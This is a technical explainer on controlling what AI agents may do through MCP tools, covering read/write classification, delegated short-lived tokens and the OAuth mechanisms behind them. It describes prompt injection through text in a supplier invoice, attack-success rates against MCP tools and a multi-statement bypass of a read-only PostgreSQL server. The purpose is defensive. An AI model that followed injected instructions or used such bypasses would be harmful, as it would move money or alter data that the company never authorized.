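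Annotations were rarer still in a smaller sample from the code-hosting site GitHub. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) from 100 popular servers. The samples are not directly comparable, because the census covered only servers reachable over the network. But in both, a host that applied the cautious defaults would treat a large share of tools as destructive writes merely because nobody had labelled them. That gives the host's developers a reason to relax the defaults, and according to Model Context Protocol, clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

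### When a description does not match the code

Neither count shows whether the annotations are correct. The closest large-scale evidence concerns tool descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, the study's software collected the main function, the helper functions it called and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then prompted a language model to judge whether the description matched this code and, separately, whether it did not. If the two answers conflicted, a further prompt had the model weigh both arguments and decide.

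Of 19,200 tools, 17,030 had a description to check. The software flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, or 11.2% of those checked and 9.9% of the full set. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools. Finding one is therefore a good reason to recheck the other tools on the same server.

The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged results by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed inconsistencies. Most tools in the full set were unflagged, so even a low miss rate means many missed tools. If the sample's rates held across the full set, the software missed nearly 400 inconsistent tools, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions were actually inconsistent.

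Hidden writes made up a minority of these inconsistencies. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code did. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of the tools checked. That category includes heavy resource use and data leaks as well as changes to stored state, and some other mismatches also concealed writes, so the study does not give an exact rate of hidden writes.

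Several of its examples would have misled someone who classified tools by their descriptions. One tool was described as requiring explicit user approval before sending an order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but it ran any statement and saved the changes. A third was described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploaded the file to an external service. Shi, Zhang and colleagues note that such gaps can come from outdated documentation as well as malice. Either way, the reviewer has to examine the code or test the tool on a copy of the system.

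### Where to enforce the split

Once a company has classified its tools, it can enforce the result at several points between the model and the data:

| Place | Effect on a write | How a write can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Discourages the model from proposing it | The model makes a mistake or follows injected text |
| Tool list | Hides the tool from the model | A client calls the hidden tool by name |
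| Gateway | Refuses the call | The call takes another route, or the classification is wrong |
| API scope | Refuses the request | The API counts a state-changing operation as a read |
| Database role | Refuses the statement | A permitted function runs with greater privileges |
| Read-only replica | Has no writable copy of the data | The same credential also opens the main database |

Instructions to the model can reduce unsafe calls considerably. Shi, Fu and colleagues tested 792 attack prompts against vulnerable MCP tools, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a defence, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. Adding warnings about the specific risk to the tools' descriptions reduced this to 6.7%, and having the model also review its calls reduced it to 0.04%. Even a warning about the wrong vulnerability reduced the rate to 9.9%, so much of the benefit may have come from making the model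 more cautious. The attacks exploited coding flaws rather than misusing legitimate write tools, and the experiment did not measure how many harmless calls the model refused. These results support using warnings as an extra layer of defence, but the rate could differ with another model or style of attack.

Leaving a tool off the list makes a model unlikely to propose it. Microsoft (2026) describes an MCP server for SQL databases that exposes only the tables and operations the current role may use. But the server must check permission again when a call arrives, because a client can send any tool name. The client's list may also be out of date. Under the July specification, servers attach a suggested lifetime to each list so that clients can store it, and a client may still show `release_payment` after the user has lost permission to use it. A server that tailors the list to each caller should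 mark it as private, so that a shared cache does not give one user's list to another.

A gateway is a convenient place for the company's own classification of tools because it can cover servers the company did not write. It should identify each tool by server as well as name, since two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, only one of which saves the results. The gateway can do little to separate reads from writes for a tool such as `execute_sql`, which has the same name whether it runs a lookup or a deletion.

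An API scope is enforced closer to the record than a gateway rule, so it also covers requests that bypass the gateway. For many vendor-hosted business systems, it is the control closest to the record that the customer can set. The customer can issue one token for reading and another for writing, but relies on the vendor to have sorted the operations correctly.

If the company runs the database itself, it can give the lookup tools an account that can only read certain tables. The database then rejects writes from those tools, whatever SQL they send. The account also needs limits on which functions it can call, because PostgreSQL allows a function to run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

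A read-only replica is a copy of the database that updates when the main one changes but cannot be edited directly. It keeps an agent's heavy searches from slowing down the system that clerks use. The copy may lag slightly, so an agent that checks it for earlier payments could miss a recent one and draft a duplicate. PostgreSQL replicas usually copy the user accounts as well, so a password for the replica also works on the main database. The company has to restrict the agent's account or block the agent's network route to the main database.

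### The flaw in the PostgreSQL server

Anthropic published a reference MCP server that let agents submit any SQL query to a PostgreSQL database but was intended to permit only reads. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, and PostgreSQL refuses writes until such a transaction ends. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that the server accepted several statements in a single query. Although PostgreSQL applied the restriction correctly, a caller could therefore end the transaction early and change or delete data in the same call.

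The same write would fail from a database account that has no permission to change anything, because ending a transaction does not give the account new permissions. Datadog Security Labs recommends such an account in any case, but warns that a caller could still disrupt other people's queries. The server reused its database connections, so a caller could set a very short time limit on one and make later queries fail. The repaired code also prevents this by accepting only one statement per call and discarding the connection afterwards.

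A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code in May and archived the project, but did not update the package that users downloaded. In August 2025 people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

Other database servers have had similar faults. *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes another server that failed to enforce its read-only mode. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in those of three widely used projects. It blames the vulnerabilities on missing or faulty checks between the server and the system behind it. Three is a small share, although an automated review may have missed some flaws. Forkast, reporting on a flaw in another PostgreSQL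 server, argues that developers wrongly treat query filters and read-only transactions as database security boundaries. The filters are still useful for catching honest mistakes and returning clear errors, provided the account behind them cannot write.

### When a read-only connector changes

A correct classification can become wrong after an update. Suppose the company installs a vendor's connector that only searches supplier records, and lets the agent call it freely. Six months later, the vendor adds a tool, `merge_suppliers`, that combines duplicate records. If the gateway permits only the tools in the company's record, the new tool stays blocked until someone classifies it. If the gateway blocks only known writes, the agent can use `merge_suppliers` immediately.

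The vendor might also add the write to an existing tool, for example by giving `search_suppliers` an optional argument that corrects misspelled names in the stored records. A list of approved tool names would not catch this. The company can store a fingerprint of each tool's full definition, including its description, arguments and annotations, and suspend any tool whose fingerprint changes. MCP's own notification is not enough, because the specification only recommends that servers announce changes to the tool list, only subscribed clients receive the announcement, and it does not identify what changed.

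A vendor can also change a tool's code without changing its definition, so the fingerprint stays the same. If the company runs the connector itself, it can stay on one version and review each update before installing it. If the vendor hosts the connector, the vendor can change it at any time, and the company's remaining protection is the credential it gave the connector. If that credential can only read, a write the vendor has added fails with a permission error. The error is a sign that someone should classify the tool again, though staff may be tempted to clear it by granting more access.

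The agent's permissions can also change without anyone editing its account. PostgreSQL by default lets every account call a newly created function, so a developer who adds a function that runs with its owner's permissions may give the agent's read-only account a way to write. The company can remove that default and, after each database update, compare what the account can do with the recorded classification.

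## Deciding whose authority the agent uses

Sorting the tools into reads and writes doesn't settle whose permissions a write should use. When the accounts-payable agent calls `release_payment`, the finance API could check the permissions of the agent's own account, those of the clerk who made the request, or both. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to decide this in advance. After an incident, their logs may record which tool ran but not who authorized the call or under what role.

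### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

With a service account, the agent logs in as itself, so the finance API never receives the clerk's name. With impersonation, the agent presents a credential that names only the clerk. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading one token for another, describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the user within the rights that the token covers. Those rights can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use.

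In practice, agents often get much more access. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says it has quickly become common for people to share their personal and company credentials with agents. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop can also act as that employee, with broad access.

With delegation, the credential names both the clerk and the agent, usually in separate subject and actor fields, so the API can apply rules to each.

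| | Service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API receives | The agent's name | The clerk's name | Both names |
| What the log can show | The agent paid, but not who asked | The clerk paid, even if the agent did it unprompted | The agent paid on the clerk's behalf |
| What a hijacked agent could reach | Everything the account permits, whoever is using the agent | Whatever the credential lets the clerk do | Only what both the clerk and the agent may do, if something checks both |
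| When it fits | Shared data that all users may see, or work with no user | Older systems that accept only a user's login, with the narrowest credential they allow | Work that a user requested, especially writes |

The condition in the delegation column matters because an API that reads only the subject field treats a delegated token exactly like an impersonation token. Jones and colleagues also don't require the company's token service to issue a token with both names.

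Delegation improves the log more reliably than it limits the agent. Systems often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. If a payment is disputed, the company then cannot tell whether the clerk or the agent released it. Delegation records both names, but not why the agent acted. If a line in a supplier's invoice prompted the payment, the log will correctly show that the agent paid on the clerk's behalf, but not that the invoice prompted it.

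A company can choose a different arrangement for each system. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, works through an agent with four tool servers:

- Document searches run under the employee's authority, so they return only what the employee could open.
- The ticketing system, which belongs to an outside vendor, also uses the employee's authority, because only the employee can grant access to that account.
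- Database queries run as the agent, because its tasks read a fixed set of tables and matching each row to an employee's permissions would take extra machinery.
- The agent can only propose an email. After an employee approves it, a separate backend sends it under that employee's authority, so the agent never holds a mail credential.

This design makes the backend a valuable target. Stevens notes that whoever controls it can act as any recently active employee on the company's own servers.

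The accounts-payable agent could use a service account for lookups if every clerk is allowed to see every invoice and order. If some clerks are not allowed to see agreed prices, they could use the agent's service account to get around the restriction by asking the agent for them. Delegation suits payments better, because clerks have different limits and the company needs to know who requested each payment.

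### What the user, the role and the task all permit

When an agent works for a user, it should be able to do only what the user, the agent's role and the task all permit. Existing work supports parts of this rule. Surapani and colleagues point out that a company may bar an agent from doing something its user can do, and may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, allows each party to pass on only permissions it already holds.

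The rule is easiest to apply as an intersection of sets. Each set contains calls, and each call consists of an operation, the record it affects and, for payments, an amount. Suppose the clerk may release payments up to €10,000, the agent's role permits payments up to €2,000, and the task covers invoice 4471 only:

```text
User  U = lookups ∪ drafts ∪ releases up to €10,000 ∪ bank-detail changes
Role  R = lookups ∪ drafts ∪ releases up to €2,000
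Task  T = lookups ∪ drafts and releases for invoice 4471

Allowed = U ∩ R ∩ T
        = lookups ∪ drafts for invoice 4471
                  ∪ releases for invoice 4471 up to €2,000
```

| Proposed call | User | Role | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Release €1,840 for invoice 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Release €1,990 for invoice 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
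| Release €2,400 for invoice 4471 | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
| Release €300 for invoice 4502 | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |
| Change supplier 118's bank details | Yes | No | No | Fails |

The change to the bank details fails, although the clerk could make it by hand, because the agent's role does not include the operation and checking and paying one invoice does not require it. The clerk's permission is not enough, because the intersection contains only operations that the clerk's permissions, the agent's role and the task all allow. The injected sentence in the invoice therefore cannot make the agent use the clerk's right to change bank details.

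A service account leaves out U, so the clerk's own payment limit has no effect. Impersonation leaves out R, so the agent could release €10,000 or change the bank details unless the token itself has narrower permissions.

The €1,990 payment passes even though the invoice is for €1,840, because the task specifies an invoice but not an amount. The company can prevent this by adding the amount and the supplier to T. The task can also allow much more reading than writing. Here it permits every lookup that the clerk's permissions and the role both allow, but payment of only one invoice.

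T is the hardest set to write down. The company's identity system already records what clerks and roles may do, but a task usually starts as a sentence. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients and time window that a task covers. It also records how far the agent may delegate the task. South suggests using AI to translate a plain instruction into formal rules that ordinary software then enforces. But if the model writes those rules after reading the invoice, the supplier's text can influence them. It is safer for the host to set the limits from the invoice the clerk selected, before the agent opens any document. That works for "pay invoice 4471", but a request to "sort out the problem with supplier 118" has no obvious boundary.

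An agent that serves a whole team answers people with different permissions. South recommends matching the agent's access to that of the people who will see its output, but finds that no popular protocol supports shared agents. Under the intersection rule, an agent posting to a team channel could read only what every member may read, which might be very little.

### Permitted calls made for the wrong reason

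The rule limits which calls an agent can make, but it does not check why the agent makes them. Suppose invoice 4471 is false and its notes state that the warehouse has already confirmed delivery. If the agent relies on the notes and releases €1,840, the payment passes all three checks. It would also pass if the agent had misread the purchase order. One reader raised this objection in a comment below NIST's post, arguing that permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access.

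Surapani and colleagues propose that the check consider where the agent's information came from as well as who gave it authority. The check could then allow a payment the clerk requested but block a change of bank details prompted by text in an invoice. This distinction is harder to draw for payments, because a legitimate payment also depends on what the supplier wrote. A more useful check for payments is to compare the invoice with records the supplier cannot edit, such as the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record.

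The rule also applies to each call separately, so the agent could release the payment for invoice 4471 twice, because both calls are in the permitted set. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Letting the task permit only one release solves a simple case like this one. South similarly proposes credentials that work for a fixed number of operations.

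Combinations of different tools are harder to limit. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

### Agents that run with no user present

Suppose the company also runs the agent overnight to match the day's invoices to their orders. Nobody has asked for a particular payment, so the agent has no user's authority to use. Jones and colleagues treat a program that acts for itself as separate from both impersonation and delegation. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) have such an agent prove its own identity and obtain a token in its own name. They rule out permanent passwords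 and keys for this.

Without a user, the intersection loses one of its limits, and there is no fresh request from which to define a task. The company can replace both with a fixed mandate that someone approves in advance:

```yaml
agent: invoice-matcher-nightly
owner: employee-12
purpose: match new invoices to orders and prepare payments
may: look up invoices, orders and suppliers; create drafts
limits: 2,000 euros per draft; 40,000 euros per night
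if_blocked: leave the invoice for a clerk
expires: 2027-03-31
```

The agent may then do only what both its role and this mandate permit. The mandate leaves out `release_payment`, so a clerk still decides each morning which drafts to pay.

Microsoft recommends giving every agent a named owner and a documented purpose. The owner approves what the agent may do, answers for incidents and can shut the agent down. But the agent should not inherit the owner's permissions, because otherwise a nightly job owned by the finance director could do whatever the director can. The company also needs to assign the agent a new owner when the old one leaves, and to have a way to retire the agent. South recommends deleting a retired agent's identity from every connected system, so that no forgotten permissions remain. Surapani and colleagues prefer to mark the identity as retired and preserve its audit records.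 A company can satisfy both concerns by removing all the agent's access while keeping its name and history.

If the nightly run used the saved token of the agent's last user, its permissions would depend on who that happened to be. If it was a junior clerk, some of the work would fail, and if it was the finance director, the agent could release far larger payments than anyone intended. The log would attribute the night's work to someone who had not asked for it. The job might also stop when that person changed departments or, worse, continue after they had left.

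This is different from finishing a task that a user did request. Just before leaving work, a clerk might ask the agent to pay invoice 4471 once the warehouse confirms delivery. The agent can reasonably use the clerk's authority that night if that authority is still limited to that invoice and the clerk still has permission to pay it. Jones and colleagues allow for this with refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens after the user has gone. The details are unsettled for agents that run as many separate programs or work across several organizations. According to IETF minutes from July 2026, participants responded to a presentation on this problem by suggesting several existing mechanisms and questioning whether the work belonged in another group.

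### How a read-only role becomes a broad one

A mandate or role also has to stay as narrow as it was when it was approved. In July 2026, Microsoft described a pattern in which the mandate or role widens once a team wants a read-only agent to fix the problems it finds.

An accounts payable agent might start by only reporting misspelled supplier names. After correcting them by hand for a few weeks, the clerks ask for the agent to do it. The finance system has no role for editing names alone, so an administrator gives the agent the "supplier editor" role, which also lets it change bank details. The agent can now redirect payments, although nobody decided that it should, and months may pass before anyone notices.

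Microsoft describes two other ways to reach the same result. A team grants an administrator role to get a pilot working and never replaces it, or it grants temporary access with no expiry date. Microsoft describes this pattern as common but doesn't say how many companies it affects. The explanation is plausible because each step solves an immediate problem. An agent can also gain capabilities without a new role, such as when a vendor adds a write tool to a connector.

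When an agent gains a new role, the intersection rule reduces the damage it can do. Even if the accounts-payable agent acquired the "supplier editor" role, it still couldn't edit bank details while paying invoice 4471, because that task doesn't include them. With a service account and no task limit, the agent could use the whole role immediately.

Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's everyday role minimal and adding write access only for the workflow that needs it, with automatic expiry. It also recommends getting new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, and regularly reviewing what an agent's combined roles allow it to do. The company that needs to fix misspelled names could write a small tool that edits only the name field and give the agent permission to call it.

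### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

All of these arrangements require the company's systems to distinguish an agent from its user. Standards bodies broadly agree on this requirement but disagree about how much new technology it needs.

NIST, the US standards agency, favours building on existing identity standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to apply current standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents inside companies. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. The paper left difficult questions open, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. NIST's August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The post calls for agents to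 have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating them. NIST expects existing standards to provide the foundation but accepts that they will have to evolve. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) likewise aims to extend companies' identity systems rather than replace them.

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, take the firmest position against new mechanisms. They classify an agent as a workload, a running program that needs an identifier and credentials like any other, and their draft combines existing and emerging standards instead of defining a protocol. At a June meeting of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, the editors argued that "AI is software" and criticized the tendency to invent new AI protocols (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026).

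When the group discussed the draft in July, several participants supported it, but one objected that it conflated definitions and another asked to separate agents from workloads. By September the group had adopted the work, and a new document had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original draft. By adopting the work, the group agreed to develop the text but did not approve it as a standard.

In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South takes a position between these and the case for something new. South finds that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent uses tools inside one company while its user is present, but may fall short when an agent works long after the request, crosses organizations or serves several users at once. South also considers an identifier for the running program insufficient, because the systems an agent contacts may need to know the agent's model, version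 and capabilities. South expects companies to start by adding these details to ordinary service accounts, and warns that if each vendor invents its own agent identity, companies will have to maintain several incompatible security models.

Nagabhushanaradhya, who contributed to that white paper, argues that OAuth and OpenID Connect lack the constructs agents need. The OIDC-A proposal adds fields for an agent's type, model, provider and running instance, and for the chain of people and agents that passed authority to it. Ni and Liu (2026), in the Huawei draft *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, also seek independent identities for agents. But OIDC-A extends OpenID Connect, and Ni and Liu start from the working group's existing designs, so much of the dispute is about which fields to add and who should define them. Some readers of the NIST post want larger changes. One, whose company has worked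 on an alternative for several years, argues for an entirely new architecture because an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organization that runs it.

The additional fields could matter if the company replaced the model behind its accounts-payable agent. An ordinary service account would keep the same name and permissions, so the finance API could not detect the change. If the token named the model, the API could reject payments until someone had tested the new one. But a company that runs its own agent can get much the same protection by recording the model in its own register and suspending the account when the model changes.

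The company has no such control over an agent that belongs to supplier 118. If that agent queried the finance system for the payment date of invoice 4471, the company would have to rely on the supplier's word for which program sent the request and on whose behalf. SPIFFE does not solve this by itself because, as South notes, it depends on controlling the infrastructure where the agent runs.

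## Issuing short-lived delegated credentials

Inside its own infrastructure, a company can verify which program is requesting access. Its token service, usually part of the login system, can then give the accounts-payable agent a token that names both the clerk and the agent, covers one task and expires within minutes. The standard procedure for this is token exchange (RFC 8693), in which a program trades a token it already holds for another, usually narrower one.

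### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the host application runs on the company's servers. The clerk signs in through the company's login page, and the host receives a token that identifies the clerk. The token's audience is the host, so the finance server should not accept it. The host uses the token only as evidence of who is asking.

Next, the agent has to prove which program it is. Anyone who copies a password from a configuration file can pose as the agent, so workload identity replaces the password with a credential that the infrastructure issues to a running program. SPIRE is software that issues such credentials under the SPIFFE standard. In a demonstration for the identity vendor Ping Identity, Carbone runs a customer-support agent on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. When the agent requests its identity, SPIRE checks facts that Kubernetes holds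 about the program, such as its service account, against rules an administrator has configured. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed, short-lived document containing the program's name.

For the accounts-payable agent, that name might be `spiffe://corp.example/agent/accounts-payable`. The document proves which program is running, not what the model has just read, so the agent gets the same document even when it is following an injected instruction.

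The agent now asks the token service for a token it can use for lookups. Without the formatting that HTTP requires, the request looks like this:

```text
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the clerk's sign-in token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (the agent's SPIFFE document)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
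resource           = https://mcp.finance.example
scope              = invoices:read orders:read suppliers:read
```

The subject token represents the person the agent is working for, and the actor token represents the agent. Without the actor token, the exchange can produce only impersonation, not delegation.

The token service then checks the request against its policy. It verifies each token separately, because the login system issued one and SPIRE the other. It should also authenticate the program that sent the request. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for more tokens. The service then checks whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` field that names the permitted program. Carbone's policy also restricts which services each program may call next, so the support agent can obtain tokens only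 for its tool server. For accounts payable, this is a good point to work out which actions the clerk's permissions, the agent's role and the task all allow.

Finally, the token service returns a new token and states its lifetime, which is 60 seconds in one of Jones and colleagues' examples. The service may grant fewer scopes than the agent requested, but it must then list the ones it granted. The response normally contains no refresh token, so when the new token expires, the agent has to repeat the exchange and pass the policy check again.

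### Two tokens for invoice 4471

The token service issues the read token at 14:00 with a ten-minute lifetime. Decoded, its main fields are:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
  "sub": "clerk-27",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/agent/accounts-payable" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.finance.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read suppliers:read",
  "iat": 1796306400,
  "exp": 1796307000
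}
```

The `iss` field identifies the token service, and `iat` is the time of issue. The `act` field identifies the agent as the party acting for the clerk.

By 14:05 the agent has matched the invoice to its purchase order and prepared a draft. It makes a second exchange and receives a token for releasing that payment, valid for two minutes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
  "sub": "clerk-27",
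  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/agent/accounts-payable" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.finance.example",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_release",
    "invoice": "4471",
    "supplier": "118",
    "amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max_uses": 1
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agents-key" },
  "jti": "release-7f3a",
  "iat": 1796306700,
  "exp": 1796306820
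}
```

The `authorization_details` field comes from Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth extension that lets a token describe permissions in more detail than a scope can. The company defines the field's contents and has to write the code that enforces them. This token deliberately has no `scope`, so a server that cannot process the payment details will find no permission it supports and should refuse the call.

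The token's details specify the supplier but not the bank account. If someone changed supplier 118's bank account at 14:04, the token would still permit the release, and the money would go to the new account. Adding the account number to the token's details would make the payment fail.

The MCP server cannot forward either token to the finance API, so it makes its own token exchange. It presents the agent's token as the subject token and receives one whose audience is the finance API. The token service should copy the payment details into the new token. If it issued a general `payments:release` scope instead, the finance API, which moves the money, would receive a token that is no longer limited to one payment.

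### What each limit stops

| Limit | Misuse it stops | Misuse that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Another server receives the token and uses it at the finance server | Any permitted call to the finance server |
| Scope | The agent releases a payment with its read token | Reading every invoice the scope covers |
| Authorization details | The agent pays a different supplier or amount | Paying the named invoice when the invoice is false |
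| Lifetime | Someone finds an old token in a log and uses it | Anything done before the token expires |
| Key binding | A thief uses a copied token without the agent's key | Calls by a deceived agent, or by an intruder who controls its machine |

An agent sets a token's audience by naming the target server in the `resource` field, as defined in the Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707). It should normally name one server per token. Jones and colleagues explain that if an agent requests two scopes at two servers, the resulting token grants both scopes at both servers. For example, if an agent requests a single token to read from a document store and release a payment in the finance system, the document store could copy the token and use it to release the payment.

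An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it. Its audience, scope and lifetime do not establish who is presenting it. Carbone acknowledges that the tokens in the Ping Identity demonstration have this weakness.

DPoP (RFC 9449) binds a token to a cryptographic key. The agent creates a key pair, and the token service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` field. With each request, the agent sends a short proof signed with the private key. The server verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce a valid proof without the private key.

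A DPoP proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. Since an MCP client sends every tool call by POST to the same address, the proof does not show whether a call looks up an invoice or pays one. DPoP also has no effect unless the server requires the proof.

### Enterprise-managed access to vendors' servers

So far, the agent and the finance server have both relied on the company's token service. An outside vendor's MCP server usually relies on the vendor's own authorization server, where each employee would have to log in and consent. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the access decision to the company's identity provider, which handles employee logins.

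The extension uses an identity assertion grant, or ID-JAG. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define this as a signed statement that a user may reach another organization's service through a particular application. If a clerk's agent needs the vendor's ticketing system, the steps are:

1. The clerk signs in to the host through the company's identity provider, and the host receives an identity token.
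2. The host sends this token to the identity provider and requests a grant addressed to the vendor's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's rules and returns a grant or an error.
4. The host presents the grant to the vendor's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token under its own rules.
5. The host calls the vendor's MCP server with that access token.

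The company's rules can separate reads from writes. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) repeats an example from the specification, in which engineers get read-only access to source code through their editor while the marketing team can read and write internal documents. This works only if the vendor offers separate scopes for reading and writing.

The extension has been stable since June 2026. Model Context Protocol lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, clients including Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code, and servers from seven vendors, including Figma, Linear and Atlassian. The extension's stable status does not mean that every listed product's support is generally available; Atlassian announced its support as a private beta. Clients also have to support the extension explicitly, because it is never active by default.

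The underlying ID-JAG specification is less settled. According to WorkOS, it was still an IETF working-group draft on 8 September, and its field names could change. The revision WorkOS describes dates from 21 May and was set to expire on 22 November 2026, so anyone implementing it now should check for a replacement.

An ID-JAG is short-lived, but the access token issued in exchange for it may not be. In Parecki and colleagues' example, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the vendor's access token lasts 24 hours. The vendor chooses the token's lifetime, so a company that wants short-lived access has to ask the vendor about it. The host may also reuse the ID-JAG until it expires, and WorkOS warns vendors that enforcing single use would break clients.

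The draft also does not guarantee that the vendor learns which agent is acting. The host may send an actor token, but the draft leaves its processing to future extensions. The grant identifies the client application, but this identifies the agent only if the application runs a single agent.

InfoQ (2026) notes that the identity provider controls who may connect and with what scope, but does not inspect the calls that follow. The company's login records can therefore show that a clerk's host obtained access to the ticketing system, but not that the agent closed forty tickets. WorkOS adds that removing the consent screen takes away a chance for employees to notice and decline an excessive permission.

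An ID-JAG is only for access across organizational boundaries. The draft forbids an identity provider from accepting its own grant in exchange for an access token within the same domain, because doing so could unintentionally broaden permissions. Ordinary token exchange is the right mechanism for the internal finance server.

### How much a stolen token can do

The number of calls a thief can make with a stolen bearer token is at most the call rate multiplied by the time left before expiry. At five calls a second, an hour allows 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 calls, and two minutes allow 5 × 120 = 600. If each call could release a payment of up to €2,000, the agent's usual limit, the most a thief could release would be:

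| Token lifetime | Calls at five a second | Most a thief could release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 432,000 | €864 million |
| 1 hour | 18,000 | €36 million |
| 2 minutes | 600 | €1.2 million |
| 1 minute | 300 | €600,000 |

A real thief would run out of drafts to release, and the bank might intervene. But even a one-minute token is dangerous if nothing else limits it. Short lifetimes do not fully protect the data a token can read, either. If `search_suppliers` returned 50 records per call, 600 calls could copy 30,000 records, which may be the entire supplier database.

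A write token therefore also needs a limit on the number of calls, the total amount, or both. The token for invoice 4471 permits one release of €1,840, so a thief could release no more than that with it, whether the token lasts two minutes or an hour.

A token cannot record whether it has been used, so another component must do so. The finance system could store the token's identifier, the `jti` field, and refuse a second release with the same one. It must record the use and release the payment as one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both find the token unused. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes single-use permits that work this way. A broker checks each permit again and marks it as used at the moment the operation takes effect.

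The limit must also cover all the tokens issued for a task. A deceived agent that has used its one-payment token can request another, perhaps for the next false invoice. The token service should therefore record what it has issued for the task and stop at a fixed total.

A short-lived token can also lead to longer access. The agent might exchange it just before it expires for a token with a new lifetime, or use it to create another credential. If a two-minute token permits the agent to create an API key that lasts a year, the two-minute limit does little to restrict access. Zhu and Wang argue that permission to create a resource should not settle whether the agent may use it, because the result may carry more authority than anyone requested. They would quarantine a new credential until a separate check has established what it can do. The company can simply leave operations that create credentials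 out of the accounts-payable agent's tools.

### Why revocation may arrive too late

The two tokens for invoice 4471 are self-contained, so a server can check either one without contacting the token service. The server verifies the signature with the token service's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. This check is fast and works even when the token service is down, but it does not reflect changes made since the token was issued. If an administrator disables the clerk's account at 14:01, the read token issued at 14:00 still works until 14:10.

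Exchanges can lengthen the delay. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one, and that whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the system. The agent's write token expires at 14:07. If the MCP server exchanged it one second before then for another two-minute token, the new one would work until almost 14:09. The token service can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. It should also check at every exchange that the clerk's account is still active.

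A server can avoid most of the delay by checking a token with the token service each time it receives one, a procedure called token introspection. This adds a request to every call, and calls fail whenever the token service is unavailable. A company could use introspection for writes and local checks for lookups, since an agent makes far fewer writes and a mistaken write does more harm. Introspection would detect a revoked token, but not necessarily a withdrawn approval.

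### The theft of Salesloft's Drift tokens

Short-lived access tokens give little protection if a thief also obtains the refresh tokens that renew them. In August 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the hackers took both access and refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

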